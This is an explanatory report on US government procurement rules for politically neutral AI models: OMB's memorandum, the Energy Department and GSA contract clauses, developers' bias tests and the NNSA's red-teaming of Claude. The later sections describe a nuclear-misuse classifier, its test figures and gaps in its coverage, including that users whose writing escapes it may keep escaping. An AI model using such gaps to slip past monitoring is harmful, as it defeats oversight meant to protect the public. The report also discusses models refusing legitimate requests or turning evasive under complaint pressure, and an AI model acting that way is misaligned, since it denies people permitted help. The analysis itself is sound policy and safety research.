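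He left the details to the Office of Management and Budget. Its director, Russell Vought, issued them on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline, in memorandum M-26-04 (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*).

### The two principles and their reach

The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The neutrality principle requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

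The principle makes an exception for judgments that users can find out about. Trump told the budget office to let vendors meet this part of the principle by disclosing, for example, the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. A developer that instructs its model to favour one side on gun control might therefore comply by publishing the instruction. But the model would hardly be a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool, and neither document explains which part of the principle would prevail.

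The order also names one dogma, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among DEI's concepts. Vought omitted "such as DEI" when he restated the principle, but his memorandum implements the order rather than replacing it.

The requirements apply to executive departments, the military departments, independent agencies and wholly owned government corporations, with several exemptions.

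| Model or use | Do the requirements apply? |
|---|---|
| Language model that an agency buys | Yes, however the agency deploys or modifies it |
| National security system, such as one for intelligence or weapons | No, but Vought encourages agencies to apply them where practicable |
| Language model under a free, open-source licence | No, but agencies should check it against the principles before use |
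| AI that a contractor chooses to use for its own administration | No |
| Language model that an agency develops | The agency decides, after considering listed factors |
| Image or voice generator that an agency buys | The agency decides, and follows the guidance on documents where practicable |

Two of the order's three examples are about pictures, but the binding rules cover only models that produce text. The exemption for national security systems excludes most models on classified networks from the rules, including Claude Gov in its main use.

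Agencies must include terms on the principles in any request for offers or order for a language model that they issue after December 11, 2025. They should add such terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before using an option to extend one. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that break the rules. The memorandum expires two years after it was issued unless the budget office's director decides otherwise.

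### Documents that agencies must request and may request

An agency has to obtain enough information from the seller to judge whether a model complies. It must always request four things:

- the acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to send feedback about outputs that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox

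None of these four items has to include a test for political bias. A card often includes test scores, but Vought did not specify which ones. A seller could therefore supply all four without telling the agency how the model handles an argument over immigration.

An agency may ask for a fuller set of documents. It can ask what the developer did in training to make answers more factual, what instructions the system prompt contains for handling disputed questions, and which outputs the filters block. It can also request the methods and results of bias tests, including tests that use pairs of prompts differing only in their political side. Other questions can cover training done abroad and changes the developer made to comply with a foreign government's regulations. If the seller did not develop the model, the agency can ask what the seller added to it. Vought suggests that models serving the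 public may need this closer review. He also tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where possible.

Hickok (2026) argues in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that sellers can satisfy the requirement with generic answers unless it sets a minimum level of detail. She points to xAI, which acknowledged political bias in its model card for Grok 4 but did not explain in any detail what it had done about it. The card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". Hickok is not a neutral observer of xAI, because her organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had asked the government to act against Grok, but the model cards are public and anyone can check them.

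### The Energy Department's contract clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) shows how one agency turned the memorandum into contract terms. On May 8, about two months after the deadline for new policies, the department issued this acquisition letter to instruct its contracting staff. Before asking for offers, an office that wants an AI system must now assess the system's likely effects and decide what bias testing it needs. A system that could affect people's rights, safety or access to services also needs written agreement from the department's chief AI officer.

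The model clause in the Energy Department's letter sets a stricter standard than Trump's order. The contractor promises that the system "will not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. The order bans only judgments that a developer builds in intentionally, but a slant that the model learned by accident from its training data would break the contractor's promise. This standard is easier to enforce, because officials can measure a slant but can rarely prove what a developer intended, though it is also harder to meet, since no developer fully controls what a model learns.

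The word "viewpoint" also creates a potential conflict between neutrality and accuracy. If an employee asks whether burning fossil fuels warms the planet, an accurate answer disadvantages the viewpoint that it does not. The clause requires answers to be both factual and neutral but does not rank the two requirements. A sensible contracting officer would put accuracy first, but a contractor would have to rely on that officer's judgment.

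Contractors must test for bias, check compliance every year and warn the department before changes that are likely to affect neutrality. The clause calls for tests on "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which leaves it unclear who writes the questions. A vendor could choose questions its model handles well, and an official could choose questions that reveal only one kind of slant.

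The department left out its management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories, because it had not worked out how to apply the policy to research. It promised further guidance. For now, the clause mainly covers AI bought for offices and services, where AI is a predominant part of the purchase.

### One complaint from report to termination

Suppose an Energy Department employee asks a model for a balanced summary of the debate over a carbon tax. The model gives five arguments in favour and one against, which it attributes to oil companies' greed. The employee reports the answer.

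The report may go to the department, the vendor or both. Vought requires agencies to have a process for reports from their staff and requires vendors to have a channel for feedback, but he does not require agencies and vendors to share what they receive with each other. Hickok objects that the vendor usually receives the complaint and decides what to do about it, although it has an obvious interest in finding nothing wrong. The Energy Department's clause reduces this problem a little by requiring contractors to give the department periodic summaries of reports, but only if the department asks for them.

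Officials then have to decide whether the summary was a fluke. Models choose their words partly at random, so one bad answer proves little. The department could ask the model for arguments for and against a range of policies and have reviewers count the dismissive answers. If 12 of 100 requests from a conservative standpoint got a dismissive answer, and 8 of 100 from a liberal one, the gap could easily be chance. With 2,000 requests on each side, the same rates would give 240 and 160, a gap that chance would almost never produce. An agency needs a large test to establish a modest slant, and many offices have neither the staff nor the money to run one. Hickok quotes the government as saying that its shared platform, USAi, has no guardrails "beyond those provided by our model providers".

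If the department decides that the model materially violates the clause, it can send the vendor a written notice. The vendor must then submit a plan and correct the problem within a set period at its own expense. For a customer that pays little, most vendors would rather add a system prompt instruction to give both sides similar space than train a new model. That may be enough to fix the carbon tax summary, but the model would keep its trained slant.

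The Pentagon adopted a similar procedure in guidance dated October 20, 2026. Contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The guidance has three templates: one for choosing which documents a purchase needs, one for requests for offers and one for contracts, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Purchasing offices can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase, so vendors may face different versions of the rule within one department.

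A vendor that fails to correct the model can lose the contract. The Energy Department can also withhold payment, switch off parts of the system or record the failure in the vendor's performance history, which other agencies consult. Vought tells agencies to make the documents and feedback channel "material" to payment and eligibility so that they can terminate for default if a vendor refuses to act. Under the order, the vendor must then pay for the model's removal, which could cost more than a vendor selling at a nominal price had earned. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), advised vendors to review the new clauses carefully because of the risk of termination and other legal exposure.

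### When a reseller holds the contract

If the department bought the model through a reseller, the notice goes to a company that cannot retrain the model. The reseller can change its own instructions and filters, and should do so if they caused the slant. To change the model itself, it has to persuade the developer, which may not want to retrain a model for a reseller with a few hundred federal users.

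The cause is also harder to find, because the carbon tax summary might reflect the developer's training, the developer's system prompt or an instruction that the reseller added. Each company can blame the other, and the department may have a contract with only one of them. The Pentagon's guidance repeats Vought's observation that sellers closer to the developer generally have more information.

The Energy Department addresses this by requiring the clause to flow down to subcontractors at every tier. This works if the developer has signed such a subcontract. If the reseller buys access on the developer's standard commercial terms, the developer may dispute that it is a subcontractor. The department partly concedes this problem in the clause by asking for information about training data only where the contractor can reasonably know it.

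Termination also penalizes the wrong company, because the reseller loses business over a model it did not train. The developer can keep selling the same model to the government through other resellers, and faces a real threat only if several agencies object to the model at once or a large reseller drops it.

### The developers' own tests of political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias a few months after the order. OpenAI's, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, came out in October 2025. It used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with questions on each topic worded from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. Another model graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions of its own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason.

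OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 per cent less bias than their predecessors. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, with liberal ones producing more than conservative ones. The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. Most people ask ChatGPT about other things, so the estimate is a poor measure of how the model behaves on political questions. An agency that writes about contested policies every day would see a higher rate.

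Anthropic followed in November with *Measuring political bias in Claude*, which used 1,350 prompt pairs on 150 topics. A pair might ask for one essay in favour of the Democratic position on health care and another in favour of the Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally helpful and thorough. Claude Opus 4.1 treated both sides alike in 95 per cent of the pairs and Sonnet 4.5 in 94 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic also counted how often answers acknowledged opposing arguments. Opus 4.1 did so 46 per cent of the time and Sonnet 4.5 did so 28 per cent of the time.

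Both companies wrote their own questions and used their own models as graders, so small differences between competitors mean little. Anthropic released its prompts so that others could repeat the test. More fundamentally, prompt pairs measure whether a model treats two sides alike, not whether it is right. A model that wrote two equally misleading essays would pass the test but fail the order's truthfulness requirement. The method does have an advantage for a government buyer. Swapping the parties in every pair leaves the score unchanged, so an administration of either party should get the same result, provided the topics are balanced.

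The order may have encouraged the companies to publish these tests, but it is a poor explanation for the scores. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 about two weeks after Trump signed the order, far too soon for it to have shaped most of their training. OpenAI had also told its models to "assume an objective point of view" in the rules for model behaviour it published in February 2025, five months before the order. Both companies sell to people of all political views and had faced complaints of left-wing bias for years.

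Developers may also have influenced the government. Vought's example of a bias test in December used pairs of prompts on political topics, the method that Anthropic had published a month earlier. Researchers had used such pairs before then, so this may be coincidence. Showing that procurement caused a change would require evidence such as a developer's statement that it altered a model to meet the rule, or scores for government and commercial versions of the same model. Neither company has published either. An earlier xAI model card admitted political bias and a later one omitted the word, which suggests that a developer could respond to the same rule by disclosing less.

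### No known termination for bias

No agency is publicly known to have ended a contract because a model was biased. Agencies do not have to publish complaints or notices, so a vendor could have corrected or withdrawn a model without the public learning of it.

The General Services Administration (GSA) terminated its government-wide agreement with Anthropic in early 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms*. GSA's administrator, Edward Forst, accused unnamed parties of trying "to politicize work dedicated to America's national security", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic's AI*. GSA was following the president's order after the Pentagon dispute, not acting on a finding about Claude's answers, though Forst's remark sounds like a complaint about neutrality.

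The best-known complaint about bias concerned Grok. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation told the budget office that the model was neither objective nor neutral, citing answers about a "white genocide" in South Africa and others that cast doubt on the death toll of the Holocaust. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". But Hickok reported that by late March 2026 the administration had taken no action and was expanding its use of Grok.

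The government may have a defence. The coalition's examples do not prove that federal employees were getting such answers, because outsiders cannot see how the versions sold to agencies differ from the public one. xAI also signed its 18-month agreement with GSA in September 2025, before the memorandum, so the new terms did not apply automatically. But officials could have tested the government version and published the result, and a complaint about Holocaust denial gave an administration serious about truth-seeking good reason to do so.

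### Accuracy, neutrality and who decides

Government has a stronger claim to neutral tools than most customers. An agency serves voters of both parties and pays for its software with their taxes, while a private magazine may want a model that shares its politics. If a model slants thousands of briefings in one direction, officials may not notice, because each one looks reasonable alone. A buyer may also specify what it wants, and a developer can still sell a different product to other customers. Trump told the budget office to allow for technical limits and avoid being too prescriptive, and the minimum set of documents Vought asks for is modest.

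Critics doubt that the standard can work. Hickok argues that language models only reflect patterns in their training data and have no way to determine what is factual. This is overstated. Developers cannot make a model infallible, but they can measure how often it is wrong and reduce that rate by training it or connecting it to reliable sources. Hickok is more convincing when she warns that the choice of training data can unintentionally bias a model.

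Neutrality is harder to define than accuracy. In August 2026, four civil liberties and technology groups told GSA that the principles were ill-defined (EPIC, 2026). By October, GSA had dropped most of the neutrality wording from its purchasing clause and instead asked contractors for "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers, as FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change and called the neutrality requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually" in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026).

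The order's vague standard gives discretion to the officials who apply it. If a housing official asks a model why black families in a city own fewer homes, an accurate answer would probably mention that lenders and federal agencies once refused to back mortgages in black neighbourhoods. An official who relied on the order's list could call this "systemic racism" and report the answer as ideological, while another could report a model for leaving this history out. The same answer could pass under one administration and fail under the next, even if the evidence had not changed.

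A developer that wants to keep its contracts can make its model more accurate, or train it to avoid subjects that might annoy the people in office. The truth-seeking principle should discourage evasive answers, and OpenAI's test counts unjustified political refusals as a fault. But users report omissions less readily than answers that offend them, so their complaints are likely to push a model towards saying less.

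## The General Services Administration's contract clause for language models

The budget office left each agency to turn the neutrality principles into its own contract terms. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed clause 552.239-7001 for its government-wide contracts. Besides neutrality, the clause covered what a vendor may do with an agency's data, who owns a model adapted for the government and, at first, whether a model may refuse a request because of its vendor's policies.

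GSA published a draft of the clause on March 6 and a heavily revised draft on June 17. Most of the detailed commentary comes from contractors' law firms and trade associations, so it focuses more on the burdens for vendors than on the benefits to agencies.

### How one clause reaches many developers

Koses (2020) called GSA "America's buyer" in *Join us for Industry Listening Sessions about Increasing Competition*. Much of its buying goes through the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of long-running contracts that agencies order from.

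GSA can change all these contracts at once. It planned to add the March draft to every new and existing schedule contract and give companies 60 days to accept, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). Contracting officers can grant exceptions to such changes but often refuse. The law firm Baker Botts points out that a company that rejected the clause would lose its place on the schedule.

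Many developers have no schedule contract for the products that contain their models. An agency may buy a search tool or a chatbot from a company that rents the underlying model from another company. GSA cannot bind a developer to a contract it never signed, so it makes the seller responsible for the developer's conduct. The March draft applied this to any "service provider", meaning any company that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses an AI system".

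In June, GSA replaced that single category with four roles. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes them as the developer that trains the model, the operator that runs it on servers, the integrator that configures it for a particular use, and the service provider that delivers the finished product. Each role has its own supplementary clause, which the company holding the GSA contract must "flow down", or write into its agreements with the companies that fill that role.

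### What changed between March and June

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is the text of the March draft. *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, quotes much of the June draft in its objections.

| Provision | March 6 draft | June 17 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, except where the model is part of a common commercial product or incidental to the purchase |
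| Government's licence | "any lawful Government purpose" | Only the purposes and scope of the contract or order, using commercially available features |
| Precedence | Over conflicting terms of the contractor or service provider | Over conflicting terms in the contractor's policies and commercial agreements |
| Refusals based on vendor policy | Banned, but with no duty to retrain the model | Ban apparently removed |
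| Custom work | Government owns it and has exclusive use | Same, but the contractor keeps its own earlier material |
| Training with government data | Banned | Banned, as are selling the data and passing it to unauthorised companies |
| Incident notice | Within 72 hours, then daily updates | Same, plus 72 hours to report any known breach of the clause |
| Political neutrality | "commercial efforts" to comply | Contractor must "ensure" compliance, but gets written notice and a cap on removal costs |
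| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors must "maximize" use of models under US control |

The March licence resembled the "any lawful use" term that the Pentagon had demanded and Anthropic had refused. GSA published it in the same week that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Baker Botts argues that the clause turned the Pentagon's demand into a standard term for every vendor. However, the dispute probably did not prompt the clause. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) write in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that GSA first circulated a draft in January, although that version may have had different wording.

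### The rule against refusals

Under the March draft, a model "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights. The rule therefore targeted usage policies, runtime safeguards and standing instructions, and largely left refusals that came from training unaffected.

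A warehouse inspector might ask a model which common chemicals explode when stored together. If a filter blocked the question under the vendor's policy on explosives, the clause would have required the vendor to let it through, but it would not have required the vendor to retrain a model that declined because of its training. A developer that wanted to keep its limits would therefore have had a reason to move them from the filter into the model, where they are harder to adjust. Six months later, the D.C. Circuit held that training restrictions into a model can count as manipulating it, so this approach would also have carried risk.

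Baker Botts also sees a conflict between the ban on refusals and the duty to be truthful, because developers train models to decline some questions that they cannot answer reliably. The conflict is smaller than the firm suggests, because the same draft required a model to acknowledge uncertainty, and a model that gives a doubtful answer with a clear warning would satisfy both rules. The harder cases are questions, such as those about drug doses, where someone may act on the answer despite the warning.

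Lawyers disagree about whether the June draft kept the rule on refusals. Letson and colleagues list it among the provisions that stayed the same, and Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation*, also treat it as still in force. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that GSA removed it, and they are probably right. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) sets out the government's rights under the June licence and includes no rule on refusals. The trade association's 25 pages of objections do not mention one either, though its members had good reason to object to it. Ramsden and Loring place the rule in paragraph (b), which contains definitions in the June draft.

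The new licence supports the same conclusion. It covers the "commercially available features" of a model, so an agency would normally get the commercial product with its refusals and filters. But this limit applies "unless specified otherwise", so an agency could ask for broader rights in a particular order. Both drafts also give vendors seven days to report a change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, so GSA evidently wanted to keep some of the vendors' limits.

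### What a developer can learn without the data

Both drafts define government data to include almost everything in a conversation. The term covers prompts, documents, answers, logs, metadata, anonymised data and synthetic data that the model produces. A vendor may not use any of this to train or otherwise improve its models, but it may keep technical measurements that contain no government content, such as processing times.

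One good reason for the ban is that a model can memorise passages from its training data and repeat them to other users, so a veteran's medical history could appear in a stranger's conversation. Ramsden and Loring also mention the concern that vendors might improve their commercial products at the government's expense.

An agency can still order a model trained for its own work. The government then owns the adapted version, and the vendor must treat it as confidential and delete its copies when the contract ends, unless told otherwise. For example, a developer that trains a model to read damaged records from the 1940s for an agency cannot offer that model to a university archive without written permission. The trade association wants contractors to be allowed to reuse such work, as they often can under ordinary federal data-rights rules. That would give developers more reason to put their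 best engineers on government projects. GSA could allow reuse of techniques that contain no government data without weakening the protection of the records.

For its general models, a developer has to learn from written reports, test results and conversations with staff. The March draft required vendors to set up formal channels for complaints and requests for improvements. The government owns this feedback, and if it includes government data and confidential information, the vendor may not use it to improve a product.

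A useful report therefore describes a failure without reproducing it. For example, an official could write that the model confuses the date of an injury with the date of a claim on old scanned forms. The developer's engineers could then invent similar forms and train the model on them. This works when someone has noticed the fault and can explain it, but it works badly for faults that appear only when engineers compare thousands of failed answers, because they cannot do this with the agency's data.

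The trade association objects that if automatic monitoring revealed a defect during government work, the vendor could not fix it in its commercial product, even if the fix contained no government data. This objection is partly overstated, since the restriction on using feedback depends on what the feedback contains. But logs and metadata count as government data, so the restriction would cover many automatic error reports. A developer that learned of a dangerous fault this way might have to find it again in its own tests before it could safely correct it for everyone.

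Test results can carry much less information than the data behind them. If an agency gives a model 1,000 questions and tells the developer only how many it answered correctly, there are 1,001 possible scores, so the developer learns at most log₂(1,001), or about 10 bits. If the agency reveals the result for each question, the developer can learn up to 1,000 bits, and the questions themselves show what kind of task the model failed. Under the March draft, GSA could run such tests at any time and did not have to disclose the questions or methods to the vendor. In June it agreed to explain its evidence, but only when it takes action against a vendor over bias.

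Keeping the questions secret stops a developer from training a model to pass without making it better at the work. An agency could get much of this benefit and still help the developer by keeping half of the questions secret and releasing invented examples that resemble the other half.

Both drafts limit when the developer's staff may see government data, but staff can learn more by talking to users. In March, GSA allowed vendors' employees to read the data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. In June, it asked for automatic controls that keep staff from viewing the data during normal operation. An engineer can still ask a claims officer to describe a bad summary, but this takes time, so a developer is more likely to do it for a large agency than for an office with 50 users.

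These limits also affect safety monitoring. A filter can flag a suspicious conversation, but if no employee may read it, the developer cannot tell whether the user was planning a crime or quoting a police report. The association asked GSA to clarify whether vendors may review conversations for safety and abuse. If they may not, the agency has to review them itself.

### A small firm between GSA and a developer

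Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool is built on another developer's model, which the company uses under standard online terms it cannot negotiate. If the tool summarises disability claims and the developer runs the model on its own servers, the June draft would class the developer as both developer and operator, and the company as both integrator and service provider. As the holder of the GSA contract, the company would also be responsible for the whole arrangement.

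The firm can meet some duties alone, such as telling GSA which model it uses, writing neutral instructions for the tool and letting the department export its records. It needs the developer's help to meet the most demanding duties.

The firm has to make sure the developer doesn't train on veterans' claims. That promise may be one of the easier ones to obtain, since some developers already make it to business customers. The limits on human access are harder to secure. If the developer's terms allow its staff to read flagged conversations, the firm breaks the clause when a reviewer opens a veteran's file, and the firm may never find out.

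The firm's ability to meet its deadlines also depends on the developer. The firm must tell the contracting officer about a security incident within 72 hours of its discovery, but the quoted passage does not specify whose discovery counts. If the developer's does, the firm will miss the deadline when the developer discovers a breach on Monday and tells its customers on Friday. The firm must also give 30 days' notice before a planned material change to the model, which it cannot do if the developer replaces the model with two weeks' warning.

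GSA also wants to know whether anyone has modified the model to comply with foreign law. A developer that sells in Europe may well have done this, but the trade association says that developers rarely share such information with their customers. Under the June neutrality rule, the firm would also have to "ensure" that the developer had followed the principles when developing the model, though the firm had no part in the training. If the department ended the contract over a slant that the firm failed to correct, the firm would owe the cost of removing the tool, up to a percentage of the contract's value set by the contracting officer. On a $2 million contract with a cap of 10 per cent, the firm could owe $200,000 for a slant that came from the developer's training.

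GSA lets the firm show that it took proper care either by writing the relevant duties into its agreement with the developer or by getting a statement from someone with authority at the developer that the developer has met them. The association argues that neither will work, because large developers use fixed terms and don't issue statements for individual customers. The precedence rule doesn't help, because it settles conflicts between GSA and the firm, while the developer has not agreed to it and can still enforce its standard terms against the firm.

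The firm could sign without confirmation that the developer complies. Baker Botts warns that this could expose it to the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses from companies that knowingly submit false claims. Employees can bring such cases themselves, and whistleblowers filed 1,297 in the 2025 financial year. An honest mistake about the developer's conduct would not make the firm liable, but the firm would struggle to claim one if it certified compliance after the developer had refused to confirm it.

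The firm could also switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The firm would then control the servers, staff access and the timing of updates. But it would still need the developer to accept the clause or confirm compliance, and it may have no contract with the developer. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called these duties unworkable for open-weight developers.

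The trade association's best suggestion is for GSA to negotiate terms with the leading developers itself and publish a list of those that accept. GSA already deals with several of them directly and has bargaining power that a 200-person firm lacks. A developer could then accept the rules once, and small firms could build on its model without each asking for the same promise.

### The comments and the outcome

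GSA first gave companies two weeks to comment on the March draft, which it had posted on its website. Baker Botts argued that this might be open to challenge because federal law requires a 60-day comment period for purchasing policies with significant effects outside an agency. After industry asked for more time, GSA extended the deadline to April 3 and postponed adding the clause to schedule contracts, as GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports. GSA then published the June draft in the Federal Register, held a public listening session on July 14 and took comments until August 3.

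Several of the June changes match what industry had asked for. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, had proposed exempting incidental uses of AI and criticised the ban on foreign components in its *Comments on Terms for AI* (2026). GSA created an exemption and replaced the ban. It also protected trade secrets and narrowed the licence. Pullin and colleagues see these changes as a response to the comments, though they may also have had other causes.

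GSA conceded less on data, where it kept the training ban, its ownership of custom work and its control over feedback. It also made the neutrality duty stricter by removing the words "commercial efforts", although it no longer named diversity, equity and inclusion as a forbidden dogma.

In August, PSC welcomed the narrower licence but asked for a phased start and lighter duties. The other association objected that no developer can guarantee a truthful model, and asked for a standard of reasonable effort and testable criteria for neutrality. The four civil liberties and technology groups that wrote to GSA that month also complained that the neutrality principles were vague.

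The June text was only a proposal. GSA said in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) that it might next issue a "deviation", which would let it use the clause without first amending its regulations, or begin formal rulemaking. By October it had issued the AI acquisition policy that FedScoop described, which drops most of the neutrality wording. That policy is limited to new contracts, so it does not by itself change the thousands of schedule contracts already in force. For the small firm, the softer wording would remove much of the risk of paying for a slant it did not create.

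## Safeguards built with government weapons experts and testers

Nuclear weapons experts in the US government helped Anthropic watch for dangerous requests to the public version of Claude, whereas the agencies in the earlier cases mostly wanted models that refuse less or answer differently. The experts work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains America's nuclear warheads and tries to keep other states and terrorists from getting nuclear weapons. Most of the public account of this work comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in presenting it as a success.

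### Tests on a top secret system

In April 2024, NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to test whether someone could misuse it to develop a weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the pilot programme was due to run until February 2025 and also cover the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

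Anthropic needed the government because it could not judge Claude's answers about weapon design itself. Suppose a tester asks Claude how to solve a design problem, and Claude proposes three methods. Anthropic's engineers may find all three plausible, but only people with access to secret research know which would work. Telling Anthropic which method was right would itself reveal a secret.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out from published science. Physicists hired to write an answer key for testing Claude might therefore create classified material themselves. A transcript in which Claude gives a correct answer could also be classified, so the testers needed a secure system to run the model on.

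The findings remain secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude ever gave dangerous help. After a year of testing, the two sides started work on a safeguard, perhaps because some answers worried them or because they expected later models to be more capable.

### From a list of warning signs to a classifier

The safeguard is a classifier that labels conversations with Claude as harmless or concerning. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, published in August 2025, compares the classifier to a spam filter.

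NNSA first drew up a list of signs that distinguish a conversation about building a weapon from one about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it, and they used it to build the classifier. NNSA also supplied example prompts, which Anthropic used to generate a larger set of artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier, and NNSA's experts checked the resulting labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

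Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so NNSA checked the classifier with invented prompts instead of real conversations, which would have made a more realistic test. The invented prompts also let Anthropic build the classifier without learning the underlying secrets.

This arrangement probably makes Anthropic's classifier less precise, because it can only use the knowledge that NNSA was free to share. In the same way, if an expert tells customs officers to look for a kind of pump but cannot say which model matters, they will stop some harmless shipments and may let a dangerous one through.

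### What the test figures mean

In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts (its recall) and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2 per cent of the prompts correctly.

These figures also reveal the mix of prompts in the test. Since there were no false positives, every mistake was a concerning prompt that the classifier missed. If s is the share of concerning prompts, then:

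s × 5.2% = 3.8%, so s ≈ 73%

A test of 316 prompts, for example, would produce all three percentages with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning prompts | 219 | 12 | 231 |
| Harmless prompts | 0 | 85 | 85 |

Recall is then 219 out of 231, the false positive rate is 0 out of 85, and overall accuracy is 304 out of 316.

Accuracy is the least informative of the three measures because it depends on the mix of harmful and harmless conversations. A classifier that flagged everything would have scored 73 per cent in this test, and one that flagged nothing would score nearly 100 per cent on real conversations, where almost nobody is trying to build a bomb.

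The classifier flagged none of the 85 harmless prompts, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show that false positives are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.5 per cent of harmless prompts would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 85. Even a much lower rate would matter in practice, because conversations about making a weapon are so rare that false positives could far outnumber correct flags, as in the earlier example of a classifier for surveillance requests.

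The results may also overstate the classifier's performance because Anthropic refined it between rounds of testing. A fair final test would need prompts that played no part in the refinement, and Anthropic does not say whether it used any.

### Results on real conversations

Anthropic has since used the classifier on real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it wrongly flagged some users who were only discussing current affairs. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second tool that summarises several flagged conversations together. This helps because a question about uranium enrichment may look suspicious alone but harmless among other questions about the week's news.

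If the classifier only marks conversations for review, a false alarm does less harm than a mistaken refusal would have done to an intelligence analyst. A student with homework on reactor physics still gets an answer. But the false alarm takes up reviewers' time, and the student loses some privacy if a person reads the conversation.

Anthropic applies the classifier to only part of Claude's traffic and has not specified the percentage. If it were 20 per cent, the classifier would catch about 19 per cent of concerning conversations, even if it matched the recall it achieved in the test. A user who held ten such conversations would have about an 88 per cent chance of being flagged at least once if each conversation had the same independent chance, but a user whose way of writing escapes the classifier once will probably escape it again.

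Anthropic's best evidence that the classifier works outside the test comes from its own red-teamers, who were sending Claude deliberately concerning prompts without knowing that the company had switched the classifier on. The classifier flagged their prompts. This was a fairer trial than the first because the red-teamers had not written the prompts with the classifier in mind. But Anthropic does not report how many prompts the classifier missed, and professional testers may not write like someone who wants to hide a real plan.

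### An objection from Heidy Khlaaf

Heidy Khlaaf, who criticised the Pentagon's reliance on developers' own risk forecasts, has a background in nuclear safety. She calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help someone build a nuclear weapon "security theater", according to AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear*. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

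She is right that a classifier adds little safety if the model has little dangerous information to reveal. But a model could help someone build a weapon without containing any secrets, by gathering scattered public facts, explaining them to people without the training to understand them, or finding mistakes in a plan. The classifier can also reveal that a person is trying to build a weapon, even if Claude's answers would have been useless to them. NNSA's testers have probably come closest to finding out how much Claude could contribute, but the public cannot see their results.

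### Testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Commerce Department has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with it in August 2024, as Axios noted. These voluntary agreements give CAISI access to major new models before and after release, but CAISI has no power to stop a release.

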